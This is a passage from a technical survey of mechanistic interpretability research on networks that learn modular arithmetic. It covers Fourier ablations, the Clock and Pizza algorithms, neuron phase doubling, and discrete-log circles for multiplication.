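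A formula can explain a much smaller share of the variance and still give correct answers. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained attention-free networks to add modulo 31. The same kind of formula, fitted only on the training pairs, explained just 57% of the logits' variance, but it classified every held-out pair correctly on its own. The remaining 43% of the variance correlated only weakly (0.235) between random initializations, which is evidence against a second algorithm that all the networks share.

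### Replacing and removing parts

Nanda and colleagues then changed the signals themselves and measured the loss again. Blind guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted one-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions u_k and v_k | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
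| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only 40 components of the logits, at the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits lowers the loss by 70%, even though it discards more than 12,700 of the 12,769 components. With the ten directions removed, the remaining signal gives the right answer a probability below 1 in 113, which is worse than guessing.

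They also deleted the 56 frequencies from the logits one at a time. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss substantially, and deleting any other did no harm. The harmless deletions are an important control, because in some networks removing any frequency does damage. Sager and colleagues ranked the 15 frequencies of their modulo-31 networks by their power in the first layer's weights. Removing the top four cut accuracy to 44%, and removing a random four cut it to 83%. Keeping only the top six left accuracy at 86%, compared with 40% for a random six. Only the comparison with random frequencies shows that their networks rely on the leading ones.

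### Restricted and excluded loss

The same filters can follow the algorithm through training. Nanda and colleagues defined two measures and computed them at successive stages.

Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only their constant term and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It estimates how well the network would do with the Fourier solution alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed from the logits and everything else is kept. Memorized answers should have power at all frequencies and so survive the removal of five, whereas answers computed with the Fourier solution should not.

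| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls with training loss | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network's performance hardly changes on training or unseen pairs. But the excluded loss rises, which shows that the training answers increasingly depend on the five key frequencies. Test accuracy jumps only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution. Before then, the memorized part adds noise on unseen pairs that outweighs the correct waves. Keeping only those frequencies makes the network more accurate on unseen pairs well before it becomes accurate without the filtering.

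The embedding spectrum, the first clue to the algorithm, lags behind the development of the Fourier solution. The Gini coefficients of the embedding and the neuron-logit map rise slowly at first and sharply only during cleanup. Someone looking for sharp spikes in the spectrum at epoch 8,000 would have underestimated how far the solution had developed.

Both measures rely on hindsight because they use the finished network's key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, and report that this gives broadly similar curves. A second weakness is that filtering a table of logits mixes information between inputs. Keeping only the waves in a + b averages over all the pairs with the same sum, and about 30% of those are training pairs. Suppose a network had memorized its training pairs, giving the right logit a lead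 of 20 on those pairs and no lead on the rest. After filtering, the right answer would lead by about 0.26 on every pair, including the unseen ones. That is too little to lower the loss much, and the restricted loss did stay high during memorization. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum acknowledge a similar leak in the excluded loss, for which they fitted coefficients on all pairs, including test pairs.

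In a negative control run without weight decay, the network never became accurate on unseen pairs, and its excluded loss did not rise.

### Other seeds and other settings

The four networks with other random seeds have different key frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the projections and then the ablations for each one. The projections used six or eight directions, depending on the network.

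| Seed | Key frequencies | FVE of the projections | Loss without key frequencies | Loss with only key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 93.9–99.2% | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 92.7–98.9% | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 95.9–99.3% | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 94.9–99.0% | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The unmodified networks all have losses of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so in each case the key frequencies alone give a lower loss than the whole network. The networks' different frequencies are compatible with a common algorithm. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other and preserves the addition rule, so no frequency suits the task better than another. All five runs also go through the same three training phases. Memorization ends at around epoch 1,400 in each run, but the timing of the later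 phases varies.

The evidence is less uniform in other settings. Nanda and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the modulus and the number of layers, and concluded that every network that generalized with weight decay uses some variation of the same algorithm. For moduli of 53 and 109, the cosine formula explains 88% to 98% of the logits' variance. But it explains only 63.9% for a network trained on 80% of the pairs, for which they list two key frequencies, 38 and 41. That network still performs the task well, with a loss of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. The list of frequencies may be too short, or the logits may contain something else. In either case, "some variation" is a broader claim than the main network's results would support.

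### What the ablations cannot separate

The ablations are not fully independent tests, because they all change the neurons' outputs or the logits. From the neurons onward, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so applying a Fourier filter to every neuron has the same effect as applying it to the resulting logits. The result for the ten directions also nearly follows from the neuron-logit map, since neuron activity outside those directions hardly reaches the logits. The tests therefore all confirm that the answer comes from waves in a + b at the five frequencies in the neurons' outputs. They don't show which nonlinear operation combined a and b to make those waves.

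The filter would also give a good result for a network that used another operation. Suppose the logits peaked at the right answer for every pair, but the height of the peak varied with a − b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. Keeping only the waves in a + b would replace the varying height with its average. The filtered network would still be accurate, and its loss would probably fall, because the pairs with the weakest peaks would gain the most.

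The quality of the fit helps somewhat to distinguish the two algorithms. Sager and colleagues constructed artificial logits for both and found that each algorithm's formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's logits. (This is 8/π², the squared average of |cos x| divided by the average of cos² x.) A fit of 81% would therefore be ambiguous, but the main network's 95% is too high for pure Pizza logits.

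A network's logits can match one algorithm while its neurons follow another. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examined a transformer that adds modulo 59 with constant attention, so its attention patterns cannot multiply anything. The Clock algorithm's plain cosine formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, although the neurons' main contribution followed the Pizza algorithm. The mismatch arose because most neurons also had a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthened the logits for the input pairs where the Pizza algorithm gives weak ones.

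Nanda and Lieberum call the details of the multiplication in the 2023 network "highly convoluted". Yip and colleagues object that the analysis described the waves entering and leaving the neuron layer but treated the layer itself as a black box, so the description could be checked only by running every input. For constant-attention networks, they show that each neuron contributes a thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and that the total area is proportional to cos(w_k(a + b − c)). This let them bound the error from the weights without running every input pair, which a black-box description does not allow. The bounds were loose, at 48% to 70% of the signal, compared with true errors of 3% to 5%.

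There may not always be a single right explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on networks that learn Boolean (true-or-false) functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several different algorithms passed the same intervention tests on one network, so passing an ablation does not make an explanation unique. These networks are much simpler than the modular addition transformer, and the finding doesn't show that the Clock algorithm has an equally good rival there.

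### The same sequence in a diffusion model

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, applied the 2023 analysis to a network that outputs pictures. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it until an image remains. In their task, handwritten letters from A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model receives pictures of two letters and must draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. The model trained on 90% of the pairs. Each pair left out of training was also left out in reverse order, so the model couldn't get unseen sums right just by swapping the inputs. In the simplest version, every letter has one fixed picture and the model draws the answer in a single step. This version of the model showed grokking, as the 2023 transformer did.

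Kim and colleagues argue that a solution "should not merely show periodicity somewhere in the network" but must also contain product terms, with one factor from a and one from b. They found only waves that depend on a single input in the attention scores and the copied content, mostly at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9 of the 11 possible. The embedding is not yet concentrated on these four frequencies, so the check that gave the first clue in 2023 would not have revealed them. In the signal that enters the neurons at the answer's position, the single-input waves have largely disappeared and products such as cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b) dominate. These products are present before the neurons apply their nonlinear function, so they must come from attention, which multiplies its weights by the content it copies. This locates the multiplication more precisely than the 2023 projections did, because those used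 signals from after the neurons.

The products alone could also come from a − b, so Kim and colleagues repeated the projection step. Because a model that draws pictures has no logits, and hence no neuron-logit map, they estimated the directions from the network's activity when the correct picture was already in the answer's place. The projections matched the sine or cosine of w_k(a + b) with an FVE of 87% to 96% at the four frequencies and at most 1% at the other seven. At frequency 1, the coefficients of the two products in the cosine were 138,910 and −139,849, which are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as a sum requires. This is good evidence that the network computes the sum. It is weaker evidence about how later layers use the sum, since the directions come from recorded activity and not from the weights applied to it, and Kim and colleagues did not repeat the Fourier ablations.

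Kim and colleagues did intervene in a harder version, with 256 different pictures of each letter and 50 drawing steps. That model reached about 94% accuracy. The signal entering its neurons was concentrated on five frequencies at the start of the drawing, and this concentration faded as the drawing went on. Kim and colleagues put a partly noised picture of a wrong letter in the answer's place and let the model continue from there. The model could still draw the right letter if they did this early enough, but never from step 20 onward. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, they could predict the step at which correction failed from the step at which the spread of power across frequencies accelerated most, with an R² of 0.84. The prediction is not reliable for every kind of diffusion model. In a simplified task with points on a circle in place of letters, models trained to predict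 the noise or the direction of change lost the ability to correct errors at steps 34 and 36, but the change in the frequency measure came at steps 3 and 1.

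## 2023: Circular embeddings with a different computation behind them

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. Both learned circular embeddings and answered every input pair correctly, but Zhong and colleagues argue that only one uses the Clock algorithm.

The two networks, Model A and Model B, each have one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and vectors of 128 values, and both trained on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs. They differ only in their attention. Model B learns its attention weights, as Nanda and colleagues' network did. Model A's weights are all fixed at the same value, so its heads add the content they copy from a and b in the same way for every pair. These heads can't multiply the two inputs, so Model A has to combine the inputs in its neurons, which receive little more than the sum of two embeddings.

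This difference is not visible in the embeddings. Zhong and colleagues measure an embedding's circularity by averaging, over its first four principal components, the share of each component's power that lies in its strongest frequency. Both models score about 99.8%.

### Reading a sum from a midpoint

Averaging two circular embeddings gives the midpoint between the points for a and b. Its coordinates are ½[cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b)] and ½[sin(w_k a) + sin(w_k b)]. The sum-to-product identities of school trigonometry rewrite them as

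X = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · cos(w_k(a + b)/2)
Y = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · sin(w_k(a + b)/2).

X and Y share a factor that depends only on a − b and sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre of the circle. Their other factors depend only on a + b and set the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza.

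The slices come in pairs because the midpoint's direction is half the angle of a + b, and halving an angle can give either of two opposite directions. On a clock dial, where each hour is 30°, 2 + 3 and 7 + 10 both give 5. The midpoint of 2 and 3 lies at 75°, but the midpoint of 7 and 10 lies at 255°, on the opposite side. Doubling these angles gives 150° and 510°, which are both the direction of 5 on the dial.

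So the network has to double an angle, which it cannot do just by adding and scaling. The Pizza algorithm does it with absolute values, using the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides are equal whenever t is a multiple of 45°, and they never differ by more than 0.17. Setting t = w_k(a + b)/2 and subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's coordinates gives

|X| − |Y| ≈ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b)).

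Turning the axes by 45° and repeating the calculation gives the matching sine:

|X + Y|/√2 − |X − Y|/√2 ≈ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| sin(w_k(a + b)).

The last step is the same as in the Clock algorithm and gives the logit for answer c:

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The Clock algorithm gives the same expression without the factor in a − b. Two neurons can easily produce an absolute value. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and their sum is |x|. The Clock algorithm instead needs products of the two inputs' coordinates.

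Different weights would not remove the factor. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the two inputs' sines and cosines at one frequency that treats a and b alike equals cos(w_k(a − b)/2) times some function of a + b. They therefore identify the Pizza algorithm by this factor rather than by the particular circuit that produces it.

### Three pairs on a twelve-hour dial

The factor makes the Pizza algorithm's confidence depend on how far apart the two inputs are. The table shows this for a 12-hour dial at frequency 1, with 0 in place of 12.

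| Pair | Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Direction doubled | Correct logit, Pizza | Correct logit, Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 45° | 90° | 0.966 | 1 |
| 0 and 5 | 5 | 75° | 150° | 0.259 | 1 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | none | 0 | 1 |

The numbers 1 and 2 are neighbours, so their midpoint lies close to the rim of the dial and has a clear direction. The midpoint of 0 and 5 lies much nearer the centre, at X = 0.067 and Y = 0.25. The absolute-value formulas turn these coordinates into −0.183 and 0.095, which give a direction of 152.6°. The exact direction is 150°, so the nearest hour to the computed direction is still 5.

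The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The pairs 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, have the same midpoint, although the three sums are 8, 10 and 0. An algorithm that uses only the midpoint at this frequency can't distinguish these pairs.

Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other in Model A's circles, but the factor for the most nearly opposite pairs is still only 0.027. Using several frequencies, mainly 17, 3 and 44, helps Model A with these pairs. When a − b is 26, for example, the two inputs are almost opposite each other at frequency 17, but the factors at frequencies 3 and 44 are 0.53 and 0.34, so the model can still get the answer from those circles.

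### Tests that separate the two algorithms

The first test, gradient symmetricity, compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the two inputs' embeddings. Each gradient is the direction of change in that embedding that raises the logit fastest. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the gradients are identical. In the Clock algorithm, the gradient for a points to the angle w_k(c − b) and the gradient for b points to w_k(c − a). The cosine of the angle between them is cos(w_k(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

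Gradient symmetricity is the average of this cosine over a random set of 100 triples (a, b, c). It is 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. Model A therefore isn't multiplying the inputs' coordinates as the Clock algorithm does. Model B's score is well above the zero of a pure Clock network, so part of its computation may depend on the plain sum of the embeddings. Two heads in the network of Nanda and colleagues also passed on this sum.

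Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct logit depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over the 59 differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. Under the Pizza algorithm, pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the value should be near 0. It is 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

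A pure Clock network would give every pair the same correct logit, which would make both standard deviations zero and the measure meaningless. Model B's 0.85 therefore means only that the variation caused by its imperfections depends little on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza algorithm and gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock algorithm. They say distance irrelevance typically ranges from 0 to 0.4 for Pizza networks and from 0.4 to 1 for Clock networks, but they draw the boundary between the two groups at 0.6.

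*On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm. It recomputed both measures on newly trained networks, using all 205,379 triples for the gradients. Gradient symmetricity separated constant from learned attention better than distance irrelevance did, but the two groups overlapped substantially and neither measure always distinguished them. Each score describes a single trained network, and the type of attention doesn't reliably predict it.

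### Isolating one circle

When a network uses several circles, the strong pairs of one frequency mask the weak pairs of another. Zhong and colleagues remove this overlap with circle isolation. They replace the embedding with its projection onto two principal components, which keeps a single circle, and run the rest of the network unchanged.

With one circle, Model A's accuracy drops to 32.8%, and it falls to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. Model B also makes mistakes with one circle, but its accuracy doesn't depend on a − b. With three circles, Model B's accuracy returns to 100%. For Model A's three main circles, the paper gives 91.4% in one place and 99.7% in another.

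After isolation, Model B's correct logits vary with a + b, whereas the Clock formula gives the same value for every pair. The researchers conjecture that the network adds the angles almost perfectly, but that one circle is not enough for the last step, scoring the answers.

They also compared all the logits of Model A with both formulas, one isolated circle at a time.

| Frequency of the isolated circle | FVE of the Clock formula | FVE of the Pizza formula |
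|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

Even pure Pizza logits would give the Clock formula an FVE of about 80%, like the artificial logits of Sager and colleagues, so an FVE of 75% is not partial support for the Clock algorithm. Someone who fitted only the Clock formula to Model A would have found a fairly good fit to the wrong algorithm. The Pizza formula's 99% is informative because it leaves almost none of the variance unexplained, while the Clock formula leaves a quarter.

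### Which networks learn which algorithm

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained networks that mix Model A's constant attention with Model B's learned attention. The attention rate is the proportion of learned attention, from 0 for Model A to 1 for Model B. Among networks with circular embeddings, low rates mostly gave Pizza scores and high rates mostly gave Clock scores, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher attention rate. They attribute this to the linear layers becoming more capable with width, while an attention weight remains a single number.

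The type of attention alone doesn't determine whether a network learns the Pizza or the Clock algorithm. After several tries, the researchers obtained a network with a width of 1,024 and fully learned attention that had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%, which makes it a Pizza network by both measures. In another network with learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually disappeared. The change from Pizza to Clock also appeared in variants with a smoother neuron response, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign in the input, as in the network of Nanda and colleagues.

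A high distance irrelevance does not by itself indicate the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network that concatenates the two embeddings and passes them to one layer of neurons. It tended to score very high on distance irrelevance, although it has no attention heads to do the multiplying.

These comparisons leave out most of the networks, because Zhong and colleagues count an embedding as circular only if its circularity is at least 99.5%. Among the transformers that reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, 34.31% of those with one layer met this standard, compared with 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Some of the excluded networks had embeddings that lay along a line or along three-dimensional curves resembling Lissajous figures, which combine waves of different frequencies. The researchers left the algorithms of the excluded networks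 for later study.

The 34.31% comes from a measure that depends on principal components, so the other two thirds may still have periodic embeddings. If two circles are about equally strong, each principal component can be a mixture of both frequencies, and an even mixture scores only 50% even though the embedding is Fourier-sparse. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* plotted one embedding using both principal components and a Fourier transform, and concluded that the principal components only loosely approximate the circles that the Fourier transform finds.

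The measure can also err in the other direction. Four pure waves at four different frequencies would score 100% without forming any circles, because the score doesn't depend on whether the waves pair up. The measure is best used as a filter for networks whose main components are easy to interpret, and the results on Clock and Pizza networks apply to that minority.

### Circles that the network hardly uses

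Model A's embedding contains six circles, but the model relies almost entirely on three of them. Each of the other three has twice the frequency of a main circle. Zhong and colleagues call these extra circles accompanying pizzas, and they help with exactly the pairs that the main circles handle badly.

Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together. At frequency 2 on the 12-hour dial, the number 1 lies at 60° and the number 7 at 420°, which is the same place. In general, the midpoint on the accompanying circle has the coordinates

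cos(w_k(a − b)) · cos(w_k(a + b)) and cos(w_k(a − b)) · sin(w_k(a + b)).

Its direction corresponds to the whole angle of a + b at the main frequency, so the network needs no absolute values here. But the factor cos(w_k(a − b)) is −1 for opposite pairs, which would make the right answer the least likely. The network therefore gives this circle a negative weight, and its contribution to the logit is −cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

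The next table shows the three pairs on the dial with this correction added. The weight 0.424 cancels the largest varying wave in the Pizza factor.

| Pair | Main circle | Accompanying circle | Main + 0.424 × accompanying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.966 | −0.866 | 0.60 |
| 0 and 5 | 0.259 | 0.866 | 0.63 |
| 1 and 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |

The correction lowers the correct logits for neighbouring pairs and raises them for opposite pairs, making them much more even, as they are under the Clock algorithm. It could in principle be very useful, but Model A barely uses it. The three main circles alone reach 99.7% accuracy, and adding the accompanying circles raises this to 100%, a gain of about ten pairs. The accompanying circles alone reach 16.7%, which is about ten times better than guessing but far too low to solve the task.

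The accompanying circles mattered slightly more early in training. In a constant-attention network at epoch 600, deleting the accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. The researchers conjecture that these circles form early to cover the weak pairs, and that weight decay later prunes their connection to the output but leaves them visible in the embedding.

This might also explain the unused spike at frequency 31 in Nanda and colleagues' network. Modulo 113, frequency 31 is the same wave, up to sign, as frequency 82, which is twice the key frequency 41. The neurons also had to make most of the products at frequency 41, as they do in a Pizza network. But the match may be a coincidence, since about one in ten of the 51 non-key frequencies is the double of a key frequency.

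### How neurons double an angle

The absolute-value formulas need only eight neurons for each frequency, two for each of the four absolute values. Trained networks use many more, and their weights look irregular. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one attention-free network with two layers of neurons, in which 44 neurons served the first circle. The combined contribution of these neurons to one output direction closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), where t is the direction of the midpoint. This shows that the neurons double the angle, but not how 44 apparently arbitrary sets of weights do so.

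Yip and colleagues found the explanation in the phases of the neurons in their constant-attention networks. Nearly every neuron receives a single frequency k with some phase φ, so its input is proportional to

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ) = 2 cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ).

The neuron's output weights also form a wave, this time over the answers c, and its phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. The weight for answer c is proportional to cos(w_k c + 2φ). In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, this doubling fitted the neurons at frequency 12 with an R² above 0.99. These neurons' phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

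Leaving aside the factor in a − b, a neuron with phase φ adds the following to the logit for c, where t = w_k(a + b)/2:

ReLU[cos(t + φ)] · cos(w_k c + 2φ).

ReLU stands for the neuron's response, which is zero for negative inputs. If φ could take every value from −π to π, this expression would trace a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase and whose width depends on the size of its weights. Adding up the neurons is therefore a form of numerical integration.

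The exact area is easy to calculate. Write θ for t + φ, so that the second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w_k(a + b − c)), and split it with the angle-difference formula. The sine part cancels because it takes opposite values on either side of θ = 0. The remaining part is

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) · ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ, taken from −π/2 to π/2,

and the integral equals 2/3. The total is (2/3) cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is largest at the right answer. If the factor in a − b is negative, it reverses the sign of the neuron's input, which has the same effect as moving θ by half a turn. That moves 2θ by a full turn and changes nothing, so only the size of the factor matters. This is where the absolute value in the Pizza logit comes from.

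The absolute-value formulas are a coarse version of the same sum. Eight neurons with equal weights and phases 45° apart reproduce them exactly, and the 2.6° error for the pair 0 and 5 on the dial comes from using only eight rectangles. A network with dozens of neurons for each frequency has narrower rectangles. The neurons' phases only need to be spread around the circle without large gaps, so the weights can look arbitrary.

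Periodic neurons alone could not have revealed this mechanism, because a power spectrum discards phases. If the output phases were unrelated to the input phases, every neuron would still have the same heatmap, single frequency and FVE, but the neurons' contributions would tend to cancel and the network would not perform addition. The algorithm depends on each neuron's input and output phases being related in the same way across the whole group.

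Yip and colleagues checked the account on 151 networks with different random seeds, and it holds for most of them. In 100 networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, excluding neurons dominated by a constant. In 78 of these, the doubled phase fitted with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. Across the 100 networks, the rectangles matched the integral with errors below 10% for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency.

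Yip and colleagues also traced how the weaker wave at twice the main frequency moves their main network's logits towards the Clock formula. A neuron's response is the sum of two parts, |x|/2 and x/2. The logits from the absolute-value part fit the Pizza formula with an R² of 0.99 and the Clock formula with an R² of 0.85. The other part is linear, so it can't double an angle, but it can transmit the weaker wave. This adds a term proportional to −cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c)) to the logits, which is the same correction that the accompanying pizza makes.

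Weight decay may explain why the correction is strong in these networks and weak in Model A. Zhong and colleagues set weight decay to 2, and Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01. This fits the conjecture that weight decay prunes the accompanying circles, although neither team tested this. The correction should also raise distance irrelevance by evening out the correct logits, so a network that computes with midpoints could score in the Clock range.

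Neurons can even remove the factor in a − b. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a single layer of neurons in which the waves in a and b have independent random phases, φ₁ and φ₂, and the output weights have the phase φ₁ + φ₂. It proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Averaging over both phases gives logits proportional to cos(w_k(a + b − c)). These are the Clock algorithm's logits, but the network produces them by adding two waves and passing the sum through ordinary neurons.

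## 2023 to 2024: Other group operations and the choice of Fourier basis

The modular addition studies compute Fourier spectra over the numbers in their usual order (0, 1, 2, 3, ...). This order suits addition because adding 1 moves every number one place along and shifts each wave by a fixed angle. Multiplication doesn't preserve this order. For example, multiplying 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 by 3 modulo 7 gives 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4. A network that multiplies could therefore work entirely with waves and still show no spike in these spectra, if its waves are periodic over a different ordering of the numbers.

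### Multiplication as addition of exponents

The right order for the modulus 7 comes from starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3, keeping the remainder after division by 7, which gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again. Because this sequence includes every nonzero number, 3 is a generator, and each nonzero n has an exponent e (its discrete logarithm) for which 3^e leaves the remainder n. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 6. For example, the numbers 4 and 5 happen to have the exponents 4 and 5, which add up to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with exponent 3 is 6, and 4 × 5 = 20 leaves the remainder 6.

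Every prime modulus has a generator, a number whose powers give every nonzero residue. Multiplying two nonzero residues adds their exponents, modulo 112 when the prime is 113. Yildirim (2026) points out in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* that these exponents allow the same Fourier decomposition as addition does. A network can therefore multiply with the Clock algorithm if its embedding places each nonzero number on a circle by its exponent. Zero needs separate treatment because no power of the generator equals 0.

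Suppose an embedding for modulus 7 contains one such circle, with one full turn over the six exponents, and puts 0 at the centre.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent e | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| cos(2πe/6) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| sin(2πe/6) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |

In the order of the exponents, this embedding has all its power at frequency 1. In the usual order, its power is as follows.

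| Frequency in the usual order | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the cosine list | 1.05 | 2.57 | 6.89 |
| Power of the sine list | 5.95 | 4.43 | 0.11 |
| Sum | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Neither list is flat on its own, but their sum is exactly flat. This is a case of a theorem about Gauss sums. The sum for frequency k multiplies the entry for n by a wave in kn. For nonzero k, relabelling kn as m turns this into the sum for frequency 1, except that the entry at m is now the one for m/k. The exponent of m/k is the exponent of m minus the exponent of k, so every point on the circle is rotated by the same angle. Rotation doesn't change the total power, so frequency k has the same power as frequency 1. The total power over k = 0 to 6 is 7 times the sum of the squared entries, which is 7 × 6 = 42. There is no power at k = 0, so each of the other six frequencies has power 7.

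When the modulus is 113, the same argument gives every frequency the same power, 113, which is 1/56 of the total. Noise in 128 dimensions has the same expected share at each frequency but varies around it by about 9%, so a perfect circle in the exponents has an even flatter spectrum than noise. Adding circles in perpendicular directions keeps the spectrum flat, because their flat spectra add up to another flat one. Changing the generator only relabels the frequencies along the exponents, so a researcher can use any generator to check for sparsity.

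### Networks that seem to use every frequency

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97 and took the Fourier transform with the numbers in their usual order. The addition network had a few strong frequencies, while the multiplication network used all the frequencies about equally, in both the embedding and the neuron-logit map. During training, the share of cosine and sine components at least half as strong as the largest one fell for addition but stayed at 100% for multiplication.

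They concluded that multiplication uses all frequencies and did not try to derive its algorithm. The Gauss sum suggests a simpler explanation. The network may have only a few circles, each of which the Fourier transform spreads over the whole spectrum. *The Discrete-Log Clock* found this for multiplication modulo 113.

The other details that Furuta and colleagues report also fit this reading. Their multiplication network's components were mostly cosines, which they did not explain. Modulo 97, the exponent of −n is the exponent of n plus 48, half of the full range of 96. A wave with an even frequency along the exponents therefore has the same value at n and −n, so it consists only of cosines when the numbers are in their usual order. An odd frequency gives only sines. The cosine bias would follow if the network's strongest waves had even frequencies. For the operation ab + a + b, which equals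 (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, the network again used all frequencies but with sines as well. The natural circle for this operation uses the exponent of n + 1. Shifting a list by one place keeps the power at each frequency but changes the split between sines and cosines, which could explain the sines. Furuta and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

They also froze the middle layers of a trained multiplication network and trained a new embedding and output matrix around them for addition. The combined network generalized sooner than one trained from scratch, and the reverse transfer, from addition to multiplication, also worked. A frozen embedding from one task hindered learning the other. These results are expected if both networks add angles, since the middle layers then only handle points on circles and the embedding determines where each number goes. The evidence for angle addition is moderate,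 because the middle layers of a subtraction network did not help even when the new task was subtraction.

A flat spectrum in the usual order can also come from waves in something other than the exponent. For a² + b², an obvious method is to look up cos(w_k a²) and sin(w_k a²) and add the angles. By a related Gauss sum, this pair also has a flat spectrum, made up only of cosines because a and −a have the same square. For this task, Furuta and colleagues found a cosine-biased embedding, like that of multiplication, and a sparse neuron-logit map, like that of addition. The method would produce this pattern, because the final answer is an ordinary sum. The embedding and output of the same network therefore need different orders.

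### From waves to matrices

Relabelling turns multiplication into addition because a × b equals b × a. It fails for operations in which the order of the two inputs matters, such as applying one rearrangement of five items after another. Yildirim reports that fixing the length of the network's internal vectors removed the delay before generalization for both addition and multiplication modulo 113, but that no network with the same constraint generalized on rearrangements of five items.

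A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The numbers modulo p form a group under addition, and the permutations (rearrangements) of n items form the symmetric group Sₙ. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrix for a can be the rotation by the angle w_k a. Its entries are cos(w_k a) and ±sin(w_k a), and multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the usual formulas for the sine and cosine of w_k(a + b). The waves in the earlier sections are therefore the entries of rotation matrices, with one representation for each frequency.

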